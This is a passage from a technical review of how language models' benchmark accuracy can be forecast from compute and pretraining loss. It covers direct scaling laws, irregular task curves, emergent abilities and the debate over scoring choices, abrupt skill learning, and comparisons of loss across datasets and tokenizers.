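Here Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. The formula has the same form as the one OpenAI used for HumanEval, and it produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose, in another invented example, that Q is 10% at some level of compute and α is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in compute then halves −log Q, so accuracy rises from 10% to 32%, then 56%, then 75%.

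The team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They then made two-stage forecasts from the same data.

| Method | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct law | 2.0% | 1.5 points |
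| Two stages, straight line from loss to accuracy | 6.7% | 4.4 points |
| Two stages, sigmoid from loss to accuracy | 6.4% | 4.7 points |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that the second stage amplifies. That is plausible, but the two-stage curves also fitted the small runs slightly worse on average, so part of the problem may be the choice of curves. The direct law's advantage may also be smaller than it appears in the table, because a separate breakdown by benchmark gives it a mean relative error of 4.7%, with 9.7% on GSM8K and 13.4% on LBPP, a coding test. The extrapolation of 6.7 times is also short compared with the OLMo 2 targets, which used about 30 and 75 times as much compute as the whole ladder did.

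The law holds only for a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, which was 20 in the main experiments. At a fixed ratio, each level of compute corresponds to one model size and one amount of data. Without that condition, the same compute could produce a large model trained briefly or a small one trained for a long time, with different scores. To relax the condition, Krajewski and colleagues replace compute with parameters and tokens:

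−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This is the Hoffmann formula without the irreducible loss, because the team assumes that a model with unlimited size and data would answer every question correctly. The team also gives a version with a lower ceiling, since some benchmarks contain mislabelled questions. It tested the relaxed law on its largest runs and on those with 160 tokens per parameter, all of which it had left out of the fit. The mean relative error was 6.4%. The smaller OLMo 2 target has about 570 tokens per parameter, well outside the tested range.

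Bhagia and colleagues had earlier tried a single-step fit and found it less robust than two stages. Their single-step formula had seven constants to estimate from 16 finished models, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted curve did not depend on model size. The newer law probably succeeds largely because it has fewer constants and uses many more finished runs.

The direct law isn't entirely independent of task loss either. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives nearly the same curve by assuming that task loss follows a power law in compute and converting that loss to accuracy, since the probability of a correct answer is e^(−task loss). The derivation also shows that the formula is accurate only when the questions in a test are about equally hard. For example, if two questions have task losses of 0.1 and 3.9, their mean loss of 2.0 corresponds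 to a probability of 14%, but the actual probabilities are 90% and 2%, with a mean of 46%.

Xu and colleagues therefore group questions by how often each of their small models solves them, and fit a separate curve to each group. They leave out groups whose scores show no usable trend, then use the forecast for the remaining questions to predict the score on the whole test. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error across eight benchmarks was 1.55%. The method requires a lot of extra testing, because every small model must answer each question 100 times.

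### When a middle quantity still helps

Predicting loss first, and then the task score from loss, helps most clearly when few of the small models can do the task. Krajewski and colleagues fit their law only to finished runs that score at least five points above chance. A two-stage forecast can use weaker runs to predict the loss, and it can fit the curve from loss to score with added data from checkpoints or, as Meta did, from older models.

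Loss also helps when the small runs use different training recipes. Chen and colleagues argue that the learning-rate schedule, model size and amount of data can all change the score a model reaches with a given amount of compute, and that the loss reflects these differences. This works only to the extent that models with equal loss have equal ability, and Xu and colleagues found exceptions in their own runs. At the same training loss, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones on C-Eval, and models whose learning rate was gradually lowered did worse on GSM8K than models trained at a constant rate. If the second effect is common, a curve fitted to checkpoints from early in a run, while the learning rate is still high, will overestimate the finished model's score.

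When developers vary the data mix, a single average loss may hide a gain in one area and a decline in another. Chen and colleagues trained models on data containing 0% to 50% code and forecast their scores from separate losses on code, mathematics and other kinds of text. Most errors were below 10%, and the forecasts were more accurate than those based on the average loss. With a fixed data mix, the separate losses rose and fell together, and using them made the forecasts worse.

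A two-stage forecast also shows which stage an error came from. For the smaller OLMo 2 model on ARC-Easy, the predicted task loss was 13.3% off, while the sigmoid's prediction was only 4.5% off when given the true loss. Once the large run has started, its measured loss can replace part of the first extrapolation.

Most of these methods need models of several sizes, so they don't help a developer who has only one run. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a small neural network on the training histories of published models. The network uses a model's scores so far and its losses on individual tokens to predict its later scores. On 66 tasks, its mean error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for sigmoid curves fitted to the average loss. The method needs a run that has already begun, so a developer can use it to decide whether to continue training but not whether to start.

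## Why does accuracy on many tasks not follow loss smoothly?

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends partly on the probabilities of the wrong options, which change much less regularly than the loss as models improve. Accuracy on a single task can therefore stall, fluctuate or even fall while the loss keeps improving.

### Counting the irregular tasks

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined the results of Gadre and colleagues for each of the 46 tasks separately, including those left out of the 17-task average. They plotted each task's score against loss on held-out text and found that only 18 tasks (39%) closely followed a simple curve like the exponential one in the original study. They sorted the other 28 into five classes. The scores in this table are invented to show what each class might look like on a test where random guessing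 scores 25%.

| Class | As the loss falls, accuracy... | Scores at five falling losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | rises along a simple curve | 28, 32, 37, 43, 50 |
| Inverse | falls | 40, 37, 35, 32, 30 |
| Nonmonotonic | changes direction | 30, 36, 33, 29, 38 |
| Noisy | rises overall, with large swings | 27, 38, 31, 46, 39 |
| Trendless | goes nowhere | 26, 24, 27, 25, 26 |
| Breakthrough | stays flat, then climbs steeply | 25, 25, 26, 41, 68 |

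CommonsenseQA was one of the real nonmonotonic cases. The paper gives no numerical cut-off between the classes, so another reader of the same plots might classify a few tasks differently.

Breakthrough tasks also count as failures, even though a sigmoid, a curve many forecasters use, describes them well. They are hard to forecast because the flat part of the curve can't be used to predict when the climb will start, as the next section discusses. The 39% is therefore the share of tasks that fit one kind of curve, and a method with more flexible curves might forecast some of the rest.

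### The same task in two studies

Ten of the tasks also appear in a study by Magnusson and colleagues (2025), which trained models on some of the same web text. To put both studies on the same axes, Lourie, Hu and Cho took 200 of its checkpoints, from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured their loss on C4, a large collection of web pages. Three of the ten tasks behaved differently in the two studies:

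- CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the results of Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in the other study.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, had a visible trend in the results of Gadre and colleagues and none in the other study.
- MMLU scores rose in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.

The second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses for the trend on BoolQ to emerge, so its result there does not really contradict the first study's. The disagreement on CommonsenseQA is harder to explain. The software that Gadre and colleagues used for testing offers fewer answer options on that task, which raises the chance level. The two studies also differed in their prompts, the number of worked examples in each prompt and the models' architecture, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

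Some irregular curves may simply come from faulty tests. An early version of the same software had wrong answers marked as correct on SIQA, a test about social situations, and Gadre and colleagues used that version for at least some of their experiments. Lourie, Hu and Cho left SIQA out of their analysis for this reason. (They also found that the choice of held-out text can change the curves, which a later section covers.)

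### What the wrong options do

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which the regularity disappears. They used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they measured how strongly a model's score correlated with its training compute, and they repeated this at each step of the calculation that leads to accuracy:

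1. Take the log-probability of the right option, which is the task loss with its sign reversed.
2. Divide the probability of the right option by the total probability of all the options, to get its share.
3. Score the question 1 if the right option has the largest share and 0 if it doesn't.

On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at step 1. At step 2, only 40% did, and step 3 lowered the correlations further. Some loss of correlation at step 3 is expected, because a score of 0 or 1 cannot follow compute closely. But the larger drop comes at step 2, where the score is still continuous and the only change is that it now also depends on the wrong options. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

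Suppose a test asks for the capital of Australia, and the larger of two models has learned more about Australian cities.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Canberra (right) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of Sydney | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of Melbourne and Perth together | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Task loss (nats) | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Canberra's share of the four options | 50% | 40% |
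| Answer chosen | Canberra | Sydney |

The larger model gives the right answer twice as much probability, so its task loss is 0.69 nats lower, but it gets the question wrong. A third model that had learned the fact properly might give Canberra 0.30 and Sydney 0.10 and answer correctly. Across the three models, task loss falls steadily while accuracy on this question goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. If many questions in a test follow this pattern at about the same loss, accuracy on the whole test becomes nonmonotonic.

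Schaeffer and colleagues found that, as in the example, the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows, presumably because a model first learns what sort of answer fits the question. But among questions where the right option has the same probability, the probability of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude.

They also argue that these fluctuations do not average out over a benchmark. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.04 on each of two questions. If the strongest wrong options have 0.035 each, it gets both questions right. If they have 0.01 and 0.06, the average is still 0.035, but it gets one wrong. So a forecaster can't work out accuracy from the average probability of the wrong options and would have to predict those probabilities for each question. They go too far if they mean that averaging never helps.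 When answers flip from right to wrong independently, a benchmark with thousands of questions will still have a fairly steady score. Averaging fails when wrong options on many questions gain probability for the same reason, so that the answers flip together.

### Accuracy can rise while the loss gets worse

Accuracy can also improve while loss gets worse. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary next-token model with 1 billion parameters for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens. Its loss on held-out text eventually began to rise, the usual sign that a model is memorising its training data, but its accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks kept improving.

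The wrong options again explain this. As the held-out loss rose, the model's loss on the right options rose too, but its loss on the wrong options rose faster. Suppose the loss on the right option goes from 3.0 to 3.4 nats and the loss on a single wrong option goes from 3.5 to 4.4. Both options become less likely, but the right one's share of their combined probability grows from 62% to 73%.

Ni and colleagues attribute the rising loss to overconfidence from repetition, which may also explain Min's HellaSwag results. They did not test this explanation directly, though the widening gap fits it. In another of their experiments, which repeated 0.5 billion tokens 192 times, benchmark scores did eventually get worse too, but only long after the loss had started to rise. Developers who train mostly on fresh text should rarely meet this problem, because their held-out loss normally keeps falling.

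### Averages, smoother scores and groups of questions

The simplest remedy is to forecast an average over many tasks. Gadre and colleagues did this with much smaller errors than they had on single tasks. The average is useful for comparing two training recipes, but it is little help in predicting whether a model can do a particular task.

Another remedy is to replace accuracy with bits per byte on the right answer. Min compared the two measures on eight benchmarks while varying the batch size. Bits per byte generally gave smoother curves than accuracy, and where the curves had a clear lowest point, it was near the same batch size that gave the lowest held-out loss. But this measure is smooth because it ignores the wrong options, so it would record the Canberra example as progress. Min's results for a batch size of 512 show how loosely it can be tied to accuracy:

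| Passes over the text | Bits per byte on HellaSwag | HellaSwag accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.937 | 35.0 |
| 6 | 0.919 | 37.6 |
| 8 | 0.909 | 40.5 |
| 12 | 0.898 | 40.7 |

Between 6 and 8 passes, bits per byte fell by about 0.010 and accuracy rose by 2.9 points. Between 8 and 12 passes, bits per byte fell by slightly more, but accuracy hardly changed.

A continuous score can also be hard to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's share for each option and the ideal share, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. This score changes gradually, without accuracy's jumps, but it was hardly easier to predict than the right option's share, because both depend on the wrong options.

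Accuracy averaged over a whole benchmark can hide opposite trends that show up when accuracy is measured separately for groups of questions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted questions by difficulty and found that, on some benchmarks, performance on the hard questions first worsened with scale and then improved, while performance on the easy ones rose, fell and rose again. The early trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat until both groups were improving.

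Xu and colleagues, whose method fits a separate curve to each group, also tried a two-stage forecast for the same 70-billion-parameter model, predicting its loss and then using the loss to predict accuracy. The two-stage forecast had a mean error of 5.29 points, more than three times that of their own method. Its largest error on any of the eight benchmarks was 9.39 points, compared with 2.68 for their own method.

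Their method still doesn't predict every question. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, only 53% of the questions fell into groups with a usable trend, compared with 94% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. To account for the rest, the team used the relationship, measured in existing models, between scores on the predictable questions and scores on the full test. That relationship may not hold for a very different model. When they reused the groups to forecast a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the mean error doubled to 3.11 points, and the forecast for MBPP, a coding test, was off by 8.11 points.

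Grouping cannot help if the small models fail nearly every question. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make such questions easier by a controlled amount, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution. Accuracy rises smoothly with the size of the hint, even in models that score close to zero without one. The researchers fit one curve to accuracy as a function of both compute and hint size, and use it to predict a large model's accuracy with no hint. On GSM8K and two harder tests, this cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The method doesn't need the pretraining loss, but it requires worked solutions or a stronger model to provide the hints.

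### Learning the shape of the curve from past runs

All these methods assume some formula for the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* instead trains a network, NeuNeu, on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For a new run, the network's inputs are the scores over the first 20% of training and the losses on 256,000 tokens. Its mean error was 44% lower than that of logistic curves (sigmoids) fitted to the average loss, even though the logistic curves were given the true loss at each later checkpoint.

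The team also trained one version of the network with only past scores as input, and another with past scores plus average probabilities on the held-out text, a stand-in for average loss. The table gives each method's mean error in percentage points.

| Task | Logistic curve | Past scores only | Past scores and average probability | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
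| ARC-Easy | 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| MMLU (mean of subjects) | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

About 90% of the improvement over logistic curves came from the flexible network and the run's past scores, and only about 10% from the token losses. The network improves on logistic curves partly because it starts from the run's past scores, while a logistic curve gives the same prediction for every model with a given loss. But past scores alone are not enough, since a general-purpose network for extending learning curves also used them and did only about as well as the logistic curves.

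Adding the average probability made the predictions worse on eight of the nine benchmarks other than MMLU. This is evidence against using a single average as a predictor, but it isn't conclusive, because this version of the network combined the averages from all the checkpoints so far into one input, which blurs how the model has changed over time.

Of the 66 tasks behind the headline figure, 57 are MMLU subjects, so the figure covers less variety than it seems to. NeuNeu keeps its advantage outside MMLU, with an error of 1.8 points on the other nine benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for the logistic curves. BoolQ remains hard to predict with every method. NeuNeu's error on it is 5.3 points, not much better than the 7.0 points from guessing the average BoolQ score of the training runs.

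### How far the 39% applies elsewhere

The 39% comes from one collection of 46 tasks, tested with one piece of software. Even if the tasks were a random sample of everything a language model might do, a sample of 46 would be consistent with a true share from about 26% to 54%.

The figure is probably too low for larger models. Gadre and colleagues trained mostly small models, and on most of the 46 tasks their 154-million-parameter model did not clearly beat chance. When most of the models are guessing, the plot will look trendless or noisy whatever happens at larger scales. Krajewski and colleagues used larger models, and their direct law fitted all 12 of their benchmarks. But they chose well-known benchmarks and left out runs near chance, so their success rate isn't representative either.

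Poor tuning of small models might be another cause. In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of training settings. For models with 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. With 16 combinations per model size, they could not reliably fit a law for the loss, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. But poor tuning explains irregular loss better than irregular accuracy. On a plot of accuracy against loss, a badly tuned model mostly stays on the same curve, at a higher loss.

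Schaeffer and colleagues found the effect of the wrong options in model families with up to 13 billion parameters, so it is not limited to very small models. It should fade as a model masters a task. Once the right option has more than half of the total probability given to the options, no wrong option can beat it, and shifts among the wrong ones no longer change the score. Accuracy is therefore probably least regular on tasks that models are only beginning to solve.

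## Why do some abilities appear only below a certain loss?

On some tests, language models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a certain value. All-or-nothing scoring explains part of this pattern, but some thresholds remain under continuous scores, and models can learn a skill abruptly while their average loss falls smoothly.

### Thresholds in size and in loss

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the published results it cites, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA, a Google family, needed 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters.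 Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters, so the flat scores did not mean that larger models would also fail. PaLM did this without the change in architecture or training objective that GPT-3's developers had suggested might be needed.

Wei and colleagues add that the threshold for an ability can vary between models. In their list, the ability tested by MMLU emerges at 280 billion parameters in Gopher but at 70 billion in Chinchilla, which was trained on more data.

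Du and colleagues therefore define emergence by loss. An ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it:

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here η is the loss threshold, and f rises as the loss L falls. The model size needed to reach the threshold depends on the amount of training data. The table uses an invented threshold of 2.10 and the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published.

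| Training tokens | Parameters needed for a loss of 2.10 |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | 126 billion |
| 300 billion | 11 billion |
| 1 trillion | 3.5 billion |

Someone who had only seen models trained on 100 billion tokens would conclude that the ability requires an enormous model.

### The threshold at 2.2

When Du and colleagues compared models at equal loss, performance on MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and GSM8K-Chinese stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the model's size. Performance on the other eight tests improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the first four tests behave differently because they are harder. RACE, one of the other eight, has a similar format to MMLU, but it supplies the passage for each question, while MMLU requires knowledge up to professional level.

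The four tests that share a threshold span two languages, but they are not four independent cases, because GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K and C-Eval is much like a Chinese MMLU. "At chance" also means only as close to chance as the test can measure. For scores near 25%, the standard error is about 0.4 points on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and about 1.2 points on C-Eval, which has 1,346. Slow progress while loss is still above the threshold could therefore go unnoticed, especially on C-Eval.

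The figure of 2.2 is specific to one mixture of English and Chinese text and one tokenizer with 65,000 tokens, so another developer can't use it as a target. Thresholds can differ between models even when their loss is measured on the same text. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, compared two versions of the open model OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training data. With loss measured on the same held-out web pages, the second version started to improve on MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss than the first.

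### The objection from scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that researchers create most of these jumps by their choice of score. Suppose a model gives each correct token a probability p, and an answer has n tokens. If errors on different tokens are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p^n. For an answer of ten tokens:

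| Probability per token | Loss per token (nats) | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

The model improves a great deal between the first two rows, but its score barely changes on a test that accepts only perfect answers. The three researchers acknowledge that errors aren't independent, but the formula gives curves much like the published ones.

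"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests this argument on four GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size. But the improvement was smooth when the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to make an answer right. Short tests also hid some of the small models' ability, since a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions. With enough questions, every model beat chance.

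More than 92% of the BIG-Bench results that researchers had labelled emergent came from two scoring rules, exact match and whether the right option has the highest probability. This suggests that the choice of scoring rule may contribute to the apparent emergence, but the figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two rules.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers was already improving in models whose scores were close to chance. They doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, since emergence also occurs on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to write a long answer. A smoother score may also measure something less useful. If the right sum is 6,363 and a model answers 1,363, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 5,000.

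### The reply from continuous measures

Du and colleagues rescored their checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the right option began to rise only once the loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved even while the loss was above the threshold, which seems to support the objection.

They argue that this early improvement isn't progress on the task. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75. A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it isn't, or 1.5 on average. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 may show only that a model has stopped favouring one letter. They count only a drop below 0.75 as progress, and their models didn't score below 0.75 until they reached the loss threshold.

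The same caution applies to some of the evidence on the other side. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that jumps in LaMDA's accuracy disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. Du and colleagues estimate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown, though this estimate depends on an assumption about how the scores were scaled.

The two sides have mostly established different things. Exact-match scoring can make steady gains look like a jump, as it clearly did with GPT-3's arithmetic. On multiple-choice exams, models make no measurable progress over a range of losses, even on a continuous score. Snell and colleagues found the same on MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a score based on probabilities. But Du and colleagues did not rescore GSM8K, where a model has to get a chain of steps right, so scoring may still explain much of that threshold. They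 also found a gradual climb below a loss of 2.2, while the objection was aimed at sudden jumps.

Later work has largely adopted this middle position. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others, and Lourie and colleagues reached the same conclusion in October 2026.

### How abrupt learning can produce a smooth loss

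If models learn some skills abruptly, it may seem odd that their loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation. They assume that knowledge comes in separate pieces, each of which a model either has or lacks, and that models learn the most frequently used pieces first. They also assume that the kth piece is needed on a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1). If learning a piece lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a, a model that has learned the first n pieces has an average loss of

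L(n) ≈ a + c/n^α

where c is a constant. This is a smooth power law, although every step in it is abrupt. With α at 0.4, the hundredth skill is needed about 630 times less often than the first. Learning it barely changes the average loss, but it can take the model from failure to success on a test of that skill.

This account would also explain why the threshold for an ability depends more on loss than on model size. If every model learns the same skills in the same order, the number of skills a model has learned can be inferred from its loss, so each skill appears at a particular loss. Different training data would change how often each skill is needed and therefore move the thresholds.

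Michaud and colleagues built an artificial case in which the mechanism works. They trained small networks on 500 kinds of puzzle, some much more common than others. In each kind, the network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones had an odd sum. The loss on each kind stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss followed a power law. The pattern was less clear on real text. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens fell at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes, which Michaud and colleagues suggest is because those tokens depend on several skills at once.

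Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, 2025) tried to separate such overlapping skills. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped its output tokens by the shape of their loss curves. The groups reflected digit position but did not reveal the skill of carrying a digit. They found carrying only when they also split each loss curve by the direction in which the model's parameters were moving.

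The largest test is Wang, Yang and colleagues' *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026). They trained more than 110 models with up to 6 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, and tracked the loss on individual tokens in context. A typical token's loss stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short stretch of training and settled on a lower plateau. Many tokens' losses dropped early, and progressively fewer dropped later. Wang and colleagues used the timing and average shape of the drops to reconstruct how fast the total loss fell. However, they fitted a curve with a single step to each token's loss, which picks out one main drop even where there were several smaller ones. The result therefore supports the idea that learning is concentrated in time, but not that each token depends on only one skill.

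They also used this timing to reduce the loss 11% faster, by giving more weight to text whose tokens were about to become learnable. That speedup would be hard to explain if the steps were only a product of the curve fitting.

### Identical runs with different outcomes

A random seed is a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that runs differing only in their seed often gain the same ability at different losses, so skills don't always arrive in a strict order.

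In one experiment, small models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 runs using different random seeds for each model size. Below a minimum size, no run did well. Above it, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew.

Variation between training runs can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose that successful runs score 80%, failed runs score 0%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 35%, 65% and 90%. The average score rises steadily from 8% to 28%, 52% and 72%. But if a developer trains one model of each size, the most likely scores are 0%, 0%, 80% and 80%. The average is a poor guide to any single run because every run scores either 0% or 80%.

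Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split on MMLU. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so they made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with 500 million parameters, replaced the weights in the last layers with random values, and trained the copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, one group of copies scored near 0% because they didn't give valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, which is chance. With the same mix, every copy of a model three times the size scored about chance or better.

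The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused it. The models had nearly the same loss on the training text but differed completely on MMLU, which is a clear exception to the rule that equal loss means equal ability. However, the two groups differed mainly in their ability to answer in the right format, and the models had an unusual history.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation in ordinary pretraining. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated series of numbers. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, at a different point for each seed. Some of the smaller models never learned the task,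 but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

They traced the leap to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Around the time of the leap, some attention heads, which each select tokens to draw on, learned to attend to the right place in the series. When they copied the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads into the checkpoint just before the leap, it could largely do the task too. Each task was a single prompt, so the result shows how one narrow skill can arrive suddenly but is little evidence about performance on a broad exam.

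Chance probably matters less for large models and broad tests. Wang and colleagues compared three training runs and found that the loss on the same tokens dropped at similar times. The three models that Du and colleagues trained also began to improve on MMLU at about the same loss, which would be unlikely if the timing were mostly luck. MMLU covers 57 subjects and draws on many skills, so skills learned early by chance partly offset those learned late.

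### Forecasting a threshold by fine-tuning

Scores at chance contain almost no information about when they will start to rise, so a forecaster who has only weak models needs some other signal. Lourie, Hu and Cho describe the threshold as a structural break, meaning that the curve follows different rules before and after it.

Snell and colleagues get one from fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task itself. They found that fine-tuned models also stay near chance until a threshold and then improve, but that the threshold comes at a higher loss, within reach of weaker models. The more examples they used, the further it moved. Their method has three steps:

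1. Fine-tune many checkpoints of a small model on different numbers of examples.
2. Fit a curve that is flat down to a threshold loss E and then rises in a straight line. Let the threshold depend on the number of examples, D, as E = k·(log D)^α + C.
3. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. The result is the predicted threshold without fine-tuning.

They fitted this to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, nearly all of which performed at chance, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the method would still have worked.

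| Test | Compute of the first model past the threshold, relative to the strongest model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These forecasts are useful, but they don't reach far ahead. As Snell and colleagues point out, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding results from models with a thousandth of its compute, though only on problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve. An error of 0.1 nats can also mean a large difference in model size. In Snell and colleagues' trial on APPS, a hard coding test, the predicted threshold was 0.15 nats below the loss of the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. They calculated that reaching it would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Meta never trained a Llama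 2 model of that size, so nobody can check the forecast.

The method also needs training examples that resemble the test. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and measured the results on a separate validation set. They warn that fine-tuning may help less with an ability that combines many skills, such as acting as an agent. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of a skill or brings out one that the model already has.

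The hints that van Adrichem and colleagues give their models use a similar idea. Other researchers forecast performance on emergent tasks from scores on other benchmarks, which a later section covers. Zhao and colleagues argue that when outcomes vary between seeds, a forecast needs both the probability that a run acquires the ability and the score it will get if it does. Snell and colleagues fitted their curve to a single series of checkpoints, so they couldn't measure how much the threshold would change with another seed.

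## What changes when the training data or the tokenizer changes?

The curve that relates pretraining loss to ability holds for one training corpus and one tokenizer. Changing the corpus shifts the curve a lot, changing the tokenizer shifts it somewhat, and changing the model's size or architecture hardly shifts it. Loss can still predict the abilities of models from different developers, but only if researchers measure it on the same text for every model and that text resembles the task.

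### Why raw losses are not comparable

Losses per token are not comparable between tokenizers, which is why researchers use bits per byte. Here two models predict the same 1,000 bytes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Total loss (nats) | 600 | 580 |
| Total loss (bits) | 866 | 837 |
| Bits per byte | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Model B's loss per token is higher, but its total loss is lower because it makes 50 fewer predictions.

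Losses measured on different texts aren't directly comparable, even in bits per byte. Program code is full of repeated names and fixed syntax, so it is usually easier to predict than web pages. If one model reaches 0.4 bits per byte on code and another reaches 0.8 on web pages, the gap may reflect only the difference between the texts. The same problem arises whenever two models train on different corpora and each developer reports the loss on its own data.

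### Translating one loss into another

A loss-to-loss law is a fitted curve that gives a loss on one dataset from a loss on another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a shifted power law works for many pairs of datasets:

L₁ = K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is the loss of a model trained and tested on one dataset. L₁ is the loss of a second model with the same number of parameters and training tokens, but trained and tested on a different dataset. E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses of the two datasets, which the team estimated by fitting a separate scaling law to each. The formula relates the reducible parts of the two losses, L₀ − E₀ and L₁ − E₁. K sets the scale of the relationship, and κ sets its curvature.

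The team trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six datasets, which included web pages, mathematics and pure code. The curves extrapolated well to models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with 20 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. Across datasets, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13, so the curves were nearly straight. K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72, so the same increase in scale lowers the loss much more on some datasets than on others.

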